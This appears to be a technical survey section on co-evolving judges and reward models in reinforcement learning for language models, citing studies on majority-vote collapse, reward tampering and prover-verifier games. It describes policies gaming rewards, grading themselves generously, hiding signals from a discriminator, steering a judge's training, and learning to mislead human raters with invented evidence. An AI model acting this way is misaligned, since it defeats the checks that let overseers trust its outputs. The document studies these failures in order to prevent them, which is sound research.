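Updating the judge less often gives the policy time to catch up, but it also gives a new hack more time to spread. Suppose a hack appears in 0.1% of outputs, and each policy update multiplies its odds by 1.2. After five policy updates, it appears in 0.25% of outputs. After 30, the average wait between judge updates in the later phase of the music study, it appears in 19%.

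The waiting rule can shorten this delay, since a hack that fools the discriminator raises the average reward and so triggers an update. But the average responds slowly to a rare hack. If the discriminator gives ordinary outputs 0.5 and the hack 3, the average passes 1.0 only once the hack makes up more than a fifth of all outputs. A hack that gets its reward from the frozen models may never trigger an update. A rule based on the highest scores in each batch would catch some hacks earlier but would also react to more false alarms.

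The delay matters most if a hack is hard to remove once the policy has learned it, as it was when Wolf and colleagues did not restart their policies. Their judges went far longer without an update than the discriminator in the music study, so it is unclear how quickly a hack becomes hard to remove.

No single ratio of judge updates to policy updates suits every task. CoRe updated its judge ten times for each generator update with little risk of losing the gradient, because the judge was too weak to get far ahead of the generator and the lower-quality real videos in the training data kept the judge's feedback informative.

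Developers can also preserve the learning signal without slowing the judge's updates if they sample a larger group of responses to each prompt. If 1% of responses pass, a group of four contains both a pass and a failure only 3.9% of the time, but a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. The larger group doesn't lengthen the time a new hack has between judge updates, but the policy has to write 16 times as many responses. Larger groups also don't help if the judge gives every response the same score.

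## Whether the judge and the policy settle on a shared error

A judge that co-evolves with the policy can still settle on the same error as the policy. In a collusive equilibrium, both score well although the policy no longer does the task. Training doesn't correct this, because a response that did the task properly would score lower than the policy's current responses.

### Mediocre stable states

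Researchers on coevolutionary algorithms also use a broader term, *mediocre stable state*, for a state that selection keeps in place although the individuals in it perform poorly by an objective measure. These individuals need not score well against each other. For example, two weak chess programs may draw every game, and selection will soon remove a mutant that plays for a win and loses.

*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair, 1998) explains such states by treating learning as a second game, or "meta-game", on top of the first. A player wins the meta-game by keeping its place in the next round of learning. It can do that by playing well, or by falling into a pattern with its opponent in which neither gets replaced, such as a quick draw.

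Their own experiment avoided this trap, although its design seemed prone to it. They began with a backgammon-playing neural network of about 4,000 weights, all set to zero. At each step they made a slightly mutated copy, had it play the original for a few games, and changed the original's weights if the copy won. These games were the only measure of quality. The network eventually won roughly 40% of its games against Pubeval, a respectable backgammon program.

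Pollack and Blair credit the game for much of this success. The dice push players into positions that neither would have chosen, no game ends in a draw, and the lead can change hands until late. These features make it hard for two players to keep to a narrow pattern that suits both. Training a language-model policy involves no dice. Random sampling adds some variety to its responses, but training can remove that variety if the judge rewards uniform answers.

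*Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning* (Ficici and Pollack, 1998) presents a game for studying when such competition keeps going. Generators produce strings of ones and zeros, and two populations of predictors try to guess each next digit. A generator gains when "friendly" predictors guess right and when "hostile" predictors guess wrong.

With only one kind of predictor, the system could settle into a stable state without skill. If all the predictors are friendly, a generator that prints 1 forever gives both sides a perfect score. If all are hostile, a generator can win by producing strings too irregular for them to learn, so that they predict no better than chance. To satisfy both kinds, a generator must produce strings that are difficult but learnable. Self-judging resembles the friendly-only version because it also lacks an opponent.

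### What majority voting converges to

He and colleagues proved what majority voting eventually does to the policy on a single problem. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy gives the answer that wins the vote at iteration k.

Suppose first that each update is ideal, meaning that it maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the *current* policy. As in the analysis of Mutual-Taught, this multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is its reward, before rescaling. Responses with the winning answer earn 1 and gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, while the others earn 0 and gain nothing, so

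$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}.$$

It is easier to see what this does in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

Each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by the same number, whether or not the answer is correct. Take β = 1, and let the policy give a certain wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time. If the wrong answer wins every vote, the probabilities develop as follows:

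| Ideal updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The first column of probabilities is also the average reward, which rises throughout. The right answer started only five points behind, but after three updates its probability was almost zero.

Real updates cover only part of this distance. If $p^*_{k+1}$ is the ideal result, He and colleagues write the actual one as

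$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta_k\,(p^*_{k+1} - p_k), \qquad 0 < \eta_k \le 1.$$

Their theorem says that $p_k$ converges to 1 under two assumptions:

1. The same answer wins the vote at every iteration.
2. The fraction $\eta_k$ never drops below some fixed positive number.

To see why, let $\varepsilon_k = 1 - p_k$ be the probability of giving any other answer, and let $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$. Substituting gives

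$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = \varepsilon_k\left(1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)(1-\varepsilon_k)}{\alpha-(\alpha-1)\varepsilon_k}\right).$$

The fraction in the bracket is positive and grows as ε shrinks, so every update removes at least a fixed share of the remaining ε. Without the second assumption, $p_k$ could rise in ever smaller steps and level off below 1. When ε is close to 0, each ideal update multiplies it by about $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 when β = 1. Earlier updates shrink ε more slowly, and the three factors in the example are 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41.

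The first assumption is more doubtful. When the policy samples very many responses, its most likely answer will win the vote, gain probability and keep winning. He et al. checked this by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 responses per step. The winning answer never changed, and its share of the vote rose from 7–15% at the first step to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

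But their main experiments used eight responses per problem. In the example above, if the other 25% of responses all give different answers, the right answer wins outright in about 36% of groups of eight. One ideal update after such a win would raise its probability to 0.59, making it the most likely answer. Actual updates are much smaller, so a single lucky vote matters less, but chance can still decide which answer prevails when the leading answers are about equally likely. The theorem describes problems more reliably when one answer is clearly the most likely.

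### One answer for every problem

The theorem treats each problem separately, so it doesn't cover the failure in Ding's small network, which ended up giving the same answer to every problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026) documents the same failure in a language model. Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained on science problems with majority-vote rewards. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer to every problem, and every response earned the full reward.

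The responses still contained useful reasoning. In a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the policy correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. The policy could evidently still solve these problems, but the reward depended only on whether the final answers matched.

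Once all responses agree, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so the state persists. Training also pushes the policy back toward agreement when an occasional response differs. Suppose seven of eight responses answer 0 and one gives the correct answer, 68.4 grams. The seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the correct one gets −2.65, so the update makes the correct response less likely.

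Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had observed a similar collapse in a larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems, taking each vote over 32 responses. Accuracy on three separate test sets at first rose about as fast as it did when training used known answers, and it peaked between steps 400 and 600 at roughly double its starting level. Then the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped, and accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the policy answered every prompt with 1, surrounded by incoherent text.

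They point out that this is an optimal policy for a reward that depends only on consistency. The policy is likely to find this solution when it is easier to learn than the mathematics. In line with this, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed stable longer on an easier problem set, and a 14-billion-parameter model collapsed on the harder set but not on the easier one.

Shafayat and colleagues used a KL penalty measured from the original model, with a coefficient β of 0.001. In theory, this fixed reference limits how far the policy can move, while the theorem's moving reference does not. If the winning answer stays the same, its odds can grow by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ over all of training, rather than by that factor at every step. With β = 1, the wrong answer in the example would stop at a probability of 0.64, but with β = 0.001 the factor is $e^{1000}$, which is too large to limit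 the policy in practice.

An experiment by He and colleagues may show the same kind of shared collapse. They collected votes once on 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates without refreshing the votes. The vote reward reached its maximum while accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. They take this to confirm the theorem. But settling on the initial majority answers would not by itself reduce accuracy to zero, so the policy must have changed in a way that affected all problems. It may have adopted a common answer, or training for so long on old responses may have damaged it.

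Earlier training can help prevent this. In the April 2026 experiments, majority voting failed on a general Llama model with 3 billion parameters until the researchers fine-tuned it on detailed reasoning for about 43,500 problems. After that, majority voting improved its accuracy, and further pretraining on mathematical text made the improvement larger. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the detailed reasoning did not have this effect. Fine-tuning on the detailed reasoning also made the model's reasoning support its final answer more often, a connection the all-zeros policy had lost.

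### Votes from an older model or a rephrased question

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training when performance peaked, which they could detect using known answers to 1% of the training problems. In another, they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, and the policy did not collapse in three passes through them. Agreement on these problems soon became so high that the reward provided little further training signal, and they acknowledge that the policy might still collapse with more training.

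In the third remedy, the original model voted on every problem before training, and these votes served as fixed labels. Training was more stable than with updated votes and reached about the same accuracy. This is the opposite of the Intuitor result, where the frozen reward failed and the updated one was stable. The results probably differ because fixed labels vary from problem to problem, so a policy that always answers 1 would earn little, while the same irrelevant but confident text can raise a frozen confidence score on any problem.

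Fixed labels don't improve as the policy does. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested two ways to keep the labels changing without letting the policy vote on its own responses:

- **Rephrased questions.** A separate language model rewrites each problem in different words. The policy answers both versions, and the vote on each version supplies the label for the other.
- **A slow teacher.** A second copy of the model votes on the answers. After each step, its weights move slightly toward those of the policy.

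The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 14,000 competition problems. Each column gives the percentage of correct answers on a different mathematics test, from the easiest on the left to the hardest on the right:

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.15 | 71.2 | 21.08 |
| Votes on the same question | 64.06 | 73.4 | 40.81 |
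| Votes on the rephrased question | 75.89 | 73.8 | 43.83 |
| Slow teacher's votes | 91.89 | 77.8 | 48.49 |
| Slow teacher's votes on the rephrased question | 90.45 | 79.2 | 48.95 |
| Known answers | 85.14 | 83.6 | 52.86 |

Rephrasing prevented collapse on an easier training set but not on this one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the easier problems are easier to reword in varied ways. A more basic limitation is that rephrasing can expose answers that depend on a question's wording, but not a policy that always answers 0, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. In one of the study's ordinary majority-voting runs, the policy had learned to do this. On one problem, it correctly calculated 142 and then concluded that the value was 0.

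The slow teacher kept training stable on both sets. If the policy starts to answer 0 to every question, the teacher still votes for its older answers, so answering 0 earns little reward. Updating the teacher also improved accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 94.0% on GSM8K with the updated teacher, but 88.4% when Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher.

However, the shared error is still a stable state when the teacher updates slowly. If the policy and the teacher both answered 0 to every problem, their votes would keep rewarding that answer. Slow updates make this state harder to reach, because the policy would have to keep answering 0 long enough for the teacher to start doing the same. The teacher closes half the gap to a fixed policy in about 69 steps at the initial update rate and about 6,900 at the final rate. The runs lasted roughly 300 steps, so they cannot show whether the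 teacher would eventually come to share the policy's error. Rewards based on known answers would make the all-zeros policy unstable on every problem that has a known answer.

### When wrong votes cancel out

The October 2026 paper *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* gives the strongest argument against the pessimistic reading of the theorem. One update draws on hundreds of problems, all of which change the same weights. With 64 to 128 problems per update, each problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's responses to that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little harm on its own problem. It matters more whether many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

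The argument rests on how vectors add up. Let $v_1, \dots, v_B$ be the contributions of B problems, s their typical length, and ρ the average alignment between two of them, which is 0 if they share no direction and 1 if they are identical. Then

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big).$$

Even slight alignment between contributions matters in a large batch. With 256 problems, contributions without a common direction add up to a vector of length 16s, compared with about 40s when ρ = 0.02 and 256s when ρ = 1.

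Measurements on a 4-billion-parameter model were consistent with this. On problems where the majority was right, the gradients computed from known answers had an average alignment of 0.022. The errors introduced by voting had an alignment of at most 0.0004, no more than random rewards produce. In large batches, the correct part of the update grows much faster with batch size than the errors do.

Another test changed only the pattern of errors, keeping their number roughly constant. The researchers reversed some of the correct rewards, either at random or by picking the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses. They then estimated how closely the resulting update would align with the correct one if the batch were very large. A value of 1 means that the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means that the resulting update points away from the correct one.

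| Reward | Responses rewarded wrongly | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Errors that follow the length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Errors that follow the length rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. When one in five rewards is wrong, the effect on the direction of training can be negligible or severe, depending on whether the errors have something in common.

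This also helps explain how voting can repair wrong majorities. On the hardest problems in MATH500, which the policy never trained on, 66 of 134 majority answers were wrong at first. After 20 steps, 13 of these were right, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. The policy had presumably learned something from other problems that carried over to these.

He et al. found a similar effect when they trained the policy on six problems separately, rewarding its confidence. The response with the highest reward was mostly wrong, yet the policy's answers to two problems outside training changed from wrong to right. Cancellation cannot explain this, because each run used only one training problem, so no other problems could have outvoted the error. Sharpening the policy's preferences may help wherever the policy already comes close to preferring the right answer.

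The cancellation result is compatible with the later collapses, since the October 2026 runs trained only one model, for only 26 steps. Even in that time, errors from different steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. After 20 steps of training on known answers, a majority vote over 64 responses was right on 84.5% of MATH500, up from 74.7% before training. Training on voted answers raised it only to 77.2%.

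A habit of answering 0 is an extreme case of a shared error. Once it spreads, the wrong votes on nearly all problems favor the same behavior and no longer cancel out. The measurements therefore explain why voting works at first, but they don't show that it will keep working. As a warning sign, developers who have known answers for a sample of problems could check whether the errors in their rewards are becoming more alike.

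### Hidden agreement in the presence of an adversary

Adding an opponent may not prevent a shared error. In a strictly zero-sum game, the two sides cannot both gain by agreeing, because one side's gain is the other's loss. But many adversarial systems also contain parts that cooperate, and the opponent may not detect how they do so.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an example involving CycleGAN, an image system that learns to convert between two kinds of picture without matched examples. One generator, G, turned aerial photographs into street maps, and another, F, turned maps into photographs. Two discriminators were trained to distinguish the generated maps and photographs from real ones. Training also penalised the difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction F(G(x)), which was meant to make the map correspond to the photograph.

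The reconstructions included small rooftop features that were not visible on the generated map. Chu and colleagues found that G had stored these details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people could not see, and F had learned to decode it. When the researchers added a little noise to the map, many of the details disappeared from the reconstruction. They could also make F produce a photograph of their choice by altering an unrelated map almost invisibly.

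The map discriminator kept learning throughout training and had real maps for comparison, but it still failed to stop the hidden signal. Its task was to detect unrealistic maps, and the signal was apparently too faint to make a map look unrealistic.

The two networks that cooperated in this case were both generators, and their training directly rewarded them for passing information along, so the case differs somewhat from agreement between a policy and its judge. It still shows that an adversary rules out only the kinds of agreement it can detect. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Dina Bashkirova, Ben Usman and Kate Saenko, 2019) later addressed the signal itself by adding noise to the intermediate image during training, which makes a faint code less useful, and by adding a discriminator that compares reconstructions with the originals.

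### Prover-verifier games

Researchers can also design the game so that useful communication is a stable outcome and empty agreement is not. Cem Anil and colleagues (2021) study such games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A *verifier* has to decide whether a claim is true, and a more capable *prover* sends it a message to try to get a particular verdict, whether or not it is correct.

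Suppose that 60% of claims are true, and that only true claims have a proof the verifier can check. The verifier wants to be right, and the prover wants every claim accepted. The result depends on who commits to a strategy first:

| Who commits first | What that player chooses | Best response | Verifier is right | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | Send the same empty message for every claim | Accept everything | 60% | 100% |
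| Verifier | Accept only claims with a valid proof | Send a proof whenever one exists | 100% | 60% |

A prover that commits to a strategy first gets more claims accepted if it doesn't reveal which ones are true. If it committed to sending proofs, the verifier could tell true claims from false ones and would accept only 60% of claims. If the verifier commits first, it can require a proof for every claim it accepts.

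If neither side commits first, training could settle on either of two equilibria. In one, the prover sends proofs and the verifier uses them. In the other, the prover sends empty messages and the verifier ignores them. The second is mediocre but stable, because the prover gains nothing by sending proofs that the verifier ignores, and the verifier can do no better than accept everything when all messages are empty.

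Anil and colleagues likewise find that the desired equilibria arise when the verifier leads but not when the prover does. In one of their experiments, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a plus sign, and the prover could point to a location. The verifier could easily check this message by looking there.

The leader has to commit to a rule with the other side's response in mind, so updating first is not enough. In an ordinary reward loop, the judge learns from what the policy has already written, and its update doesn't account for how the policy will react. To bring the judge closer to a leading role, developers could train policies against several candidate judges and keep the one whose policy does best on an outside measure.

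Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues (2024) applied a related game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and trained in rounds:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
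4. The new solutions become training data for the next verifier.

Without a sneaky prover, a helpful prover and a verifier could come to rely on a superficial sign of correctness, such as a confident closing phrase. This would work as long as only correct solutions contained the phrase. A sneaky prover can earn reward by copying the phrase into wrong solutions, and training on these teaches the next verifier not to rely on it. CycleGAN's training had no player that gained by exploiting the hidden signal.

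Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time to check the solutions also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the solutions became harder for people to check. Since the improvements also helped people, the policy and the small verifier had not merely settled on conventions that worked only between them.

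The same training also made the sneaky prover's solutions harder for people to judge correctly, so a developer would have to keep that model out of use. The method also depends on known answers, because they determine which solutions earn reward in each role. Without known answers, the developer would need another way to tell a convincing correct solution from a convincing wrong one before the sneaky prover could expose a shared error.

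## Whether the policy can influence what the reward learns

In the prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues, the provers' solutions became training data for the next verifier. Most co-evolving rewards reuse the policy's outputs in a similar way. A policy can exploit even a frozen reward by writing outputs that the judge overrates, but when its outputs also train the next judge, it can write ones that make that judge more generous.

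Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, separate these effects with the chain rule. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the judge's parameters, and J(θ, φ) the average score that the judge gives the policy. Let φ\*(θ) be the judge that results from refitting on that policy's outputs. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{present judge}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{change in the judge}}.$$

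The present-judge term covers everything the policy can gain from the current judge, whether by real improvement or by hacking. The other term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, covers what the policy gains by altering the judge. Parameter steering is zero when the reward is frozen, because nothing the policy writes affects φ.

Suppose a judge gives too much credit for citations, and a policy exploits this by padding its answers with invented ones. If human raters don't check the citations and prefer the padded answers, the next judge trained on their preferences will give citations even more credit, so the policy will have influenced what the judge learns.

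### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. A learning process assigns each complete history h of the agent's actions and observations a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h). The agent knows how this process works and plans to score well on whatever reward function it ends up with.

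They define two properties that a safe process should have:

- A process is **unriggable** if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to learn. In symbols, $\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$ is the same for every policy π, and this holds from any point in the history onwards.
- A process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment alone settles the reward. There must be a rule P(R | μ), which depends only on the environment μ, such that $P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$. The agent's experience then only tells it which environment it is in.

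Every uninfluenceable reward-learning process is unriggable, because the agent's choices cannot change which environment it started in. An unriggable process may still be influenceable, but some uninfluenceable process, defined over a large enough set of environments, has the same expected rewards and so leads to the same best behaviour.

Their running example has just two actions. A child can ask either its mother or its father which career to pursue, and the answer fixes the child's reward function. The banker reward is easy to earn and pays 10, while the doctor reward pays 1. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what it believes about its parents:

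| The child's belief | Chance of the banker reward if it asks its mother | If it asks its father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

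In the riggable case, the child asks its mother and collects 10. It would still ask her if doing so lowered the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking her would then be worse than asking its father under both the banker reward (9 instead of 10) and the doctor reward (0 instead of 1), but the child compares 9 from asking its mother with 1 from asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that any riggable process can produce a guaranteed loss like this after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

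An agent can also increase its expected reward by not asking which reward is correct. In a small grid world, the agent is a child whose parents would both say "doctor" if asked, but if it asks neither, it continues to give the banker and doctor rewards equal probability. Going straight for the banker's money then has an expected reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, where 0.1 is the penalty for the step. The agent learned to do this, although under the doctor reward it earned −0.1 when it could have earned 0.9.

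Unriggable processes can go wrong too. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it may swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

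In a reward loop, the policy's outputs are the questions and the labels are the answers. If the labels are accurate and the judge learns from them perfectly, the policy's choice of outputs affects only how quickly the judge learns. But a judge of limited capacity fits best on the kinds of output the policy produces most, so the policy's behaviour partly determines where the judge's errors lie. In Mutual-Taught, the policy also influences the labels, because the newer policy's response is labelled as the better one.

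Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by having the agent pursue the reward that would have resulted if a fixed default policy had been acting. Taken literally, this would mean training the judge on a fixed policy's outputs, which gives up the coverage of new outputs that updating was meant to provide. A frozen judge trained on the starting policy's outputs is roughly this design, and it is vulnerable to distribution shift as the policy changes.

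### Models that grade themselves

The simplest way for a policy to control its reward is to write the reward itself. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

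- **Control:** the external score was the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade, from 0 to 1, was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Reward also tracked accuracy in the Honest condition, so asking for a grade did not by itself make reward diverge from accuracy.

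Cutting the link between grade and reward reduced grade inflation (the average grade minus the average accuracy) but did not always remove it. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 with the link and 0.55 without it, so the model was evidently overconfident about its summaries even when high grades earned no reward. On the other two tasks, inflation without the link was close to zero or negative.

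Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because their quality is ambiguous, but part of the difference may come from how inflation is measured. Grades cannot exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy, which leaves little room for inflation on tasks the model does well. The inflation of about 0.20 on film reviews may therefore reflect higher accuracy rather than more honest grading. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right in the Selfgrade condition, so inflating grades did not always mean abandoning the task.

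These experiments show that ordinary reinforcement learning readily finds a reward channel that the policy controls, but not that a policy can train its judge to be lenient. The model wrote the grade and received the reward within one update, so it needed no foresight, and no separate judge learned from its outputs. In a loop with a separate judge, the policy would benefit from changing the judge only after the next refit.

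### Misleading human raters

The policy's outputs can affect human labels, even though those labels come from outside the loop. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case from the system of Christiano and colleagues, in which people kept comparing clips while the agent trained. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight, so that it looked to the raters like a successful grasp. New comparisons could not correct this because the raters saw the same misleading view each time. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

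The same can happen with text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program, and they were paid more when they judged correctly. Two question-answering models were trained against different judges, one fitted to ratings of similar answers and the other to general chat preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which roughly imitated how people check code.

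| | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judge | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general judge | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The question-answering models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the raters' own tests while failing others. With the task-specific judge, raters accepted 41.0% of the model's answers before training and 65.1% after, counting only questions it got wrong both times.

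Wen and colleagues kept the rewards frozen in these experiments, so they did not test what would happen if a judge learned from the new ratings. The error rates suggest that this could make the judge worse. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time, and the raters in the first row were wrong more often than that. A judge retrained on their verdicts would get more wrong labels than right ones, and the update would reinforce the policy's misleading arguments.

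Collecting more ratings reduces random errors but not errors that raters share. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale. If those differences are random, they average out over many raters. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers tried to tell from text alone whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to work. Their majority verdict missed all 15 responses that had followed them. The test was small and deliberately difficult, but adding raters won't help if the text doesn't contain the evidence. More time or better tools might help.

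### What the training objective leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues' agent plans ahead for the reward it will eventually learn, but language models usually aren't trained to do this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the common formulation, in which an episode consists of one prompt and one response. The update treats the judge as fixed, so it follows only the present-judge term of the chain rule and doesn't reward a response for raising the next judge's scores.

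Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an agent that plans by its current reward function has no incentive to tamper with it deliberately. In their example, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can visit a user who corrects the mistake, or it can change the settings itself. An agent that plans for its future rewards changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both. An agent that plans only by its current reward function, and ignores that the function may change, has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings. This conclusion requires that the reward function affects the world only through the agent, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world.

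However, a policy can influence the judge even when it has no incentive to do so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that manipulation can be the best strategy even for an agent that looks only one step ahead, if people evaluate its output after the output has affected them. Flattery or false authority can raise a single response's rating in this way. When a learned judge supplies the reward, a policy can pick up such habits simply because the judge overrates them. If the habits also sway the raters, the judge's next refit will not correct them, even though the policy had no incentive to affect it.

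Gauthier and colleagues argue that ignoring the steering term can be harmful. They simulated a policy and a small neural-network judge that received the exact true quality of each output. The policy improved at first, then drifted away from the best output. Either using a larger judge or keeping all the old training data largely removed the problem. The failure therefore came from the judge's limited capacity and the loss of old training data, and it required neither false labels nor a policy that planned ahead.

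They propose putting a simplified steering term back. Suppose a judge with score r(y) receives a label ℓ for response y, and takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared error ½(r(y) − ℓ)². To a first approximation, its score for y changes by

$$\Delta r(y) \approx -\eta\,\big(r(y)-\ell\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2.$$

If the label is accurate, an overrated response will score lower after the next refit. Foresight therefore makes a policy more honest, because it gives the policy an incentive to avoid overrated responses before the judge learns to penalise them.

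The same formula gives the opposite result if the policy can influence the label. If $\eta\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$ is 0.5 and the judge scores a poor response at 0.8, an accurate label of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.5, but a fooled rater's label of 1 raises it to 0.9. A farsighted policy would then seek responses that fool raters. The safety of foresight therefore depends on the labels, and Gauthier and colleagues tested it with labels that the policy could not corrupt this way.

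The language-model test used a policy with 1 billion parameters and a frozen model in place of human raters. At each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight responses and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, another language model preferred the corrected policy's answers 440 times and the standard policy's 256 times, with 121 ties. But this correction used the frozen model's labels for every candidate, so the extra labels may account for some of the gain. A version that estimated the correction from changes in the judge won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. Each method had only one training run.

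Developers can also reintroduce the incentive by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test in which cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward should never learn to cooperate, and simple learning algorithms almost never did. But when they trained a population of agents and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, many agents cooperated, because selection favoured those that were benefiting from their own earlier choices. Even without selection, one standard algorithm set to ignore future rewards kept cooperating in three of five runs, apparently because it failed to separate the effects of its past and present actions.

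Language-model developers run a similar outer loop when they train several policies and keep the best one. If they score each policy with the judge that evolved alongside it, they will favour policies whose judges became lenient, even though no single update rewards leniency. They can avoid this by scoring all the candidates with the same held-out judge, as Ye and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

Krueger and colleagues tried a different remedy, moving the agents between copies of the environment so that one agent's investment benefited another. This nearly eliminated the unwanted cooperation in their simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. The equivalent in a reward loop would be to score each policy with a judge trained on another policy's outputs. If a policy's outputs made the judge trained on them more lenient, a different policy would then benefit.

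## Whether the repairs hold against a new attacker

A judge trained on another policy's outputs is harder for a policy to influence, but it isn't trained to find that policy's weaknesses. A more demanding test is to freeze one side after training, then train a new opponent only to beat it. The most thorough tests of this kind used programs that play the board game Go, and new attackers defeated every repair that researchers tested this way.

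### Exploitability

In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let u(y, x) be the average payoff to an attacker y who plays against a fixed player x. Let v be the attacker's payoff if both sides played optimally. The *exploitability* of x is

$$E(x) = \max_y u(y,x) - v.$$

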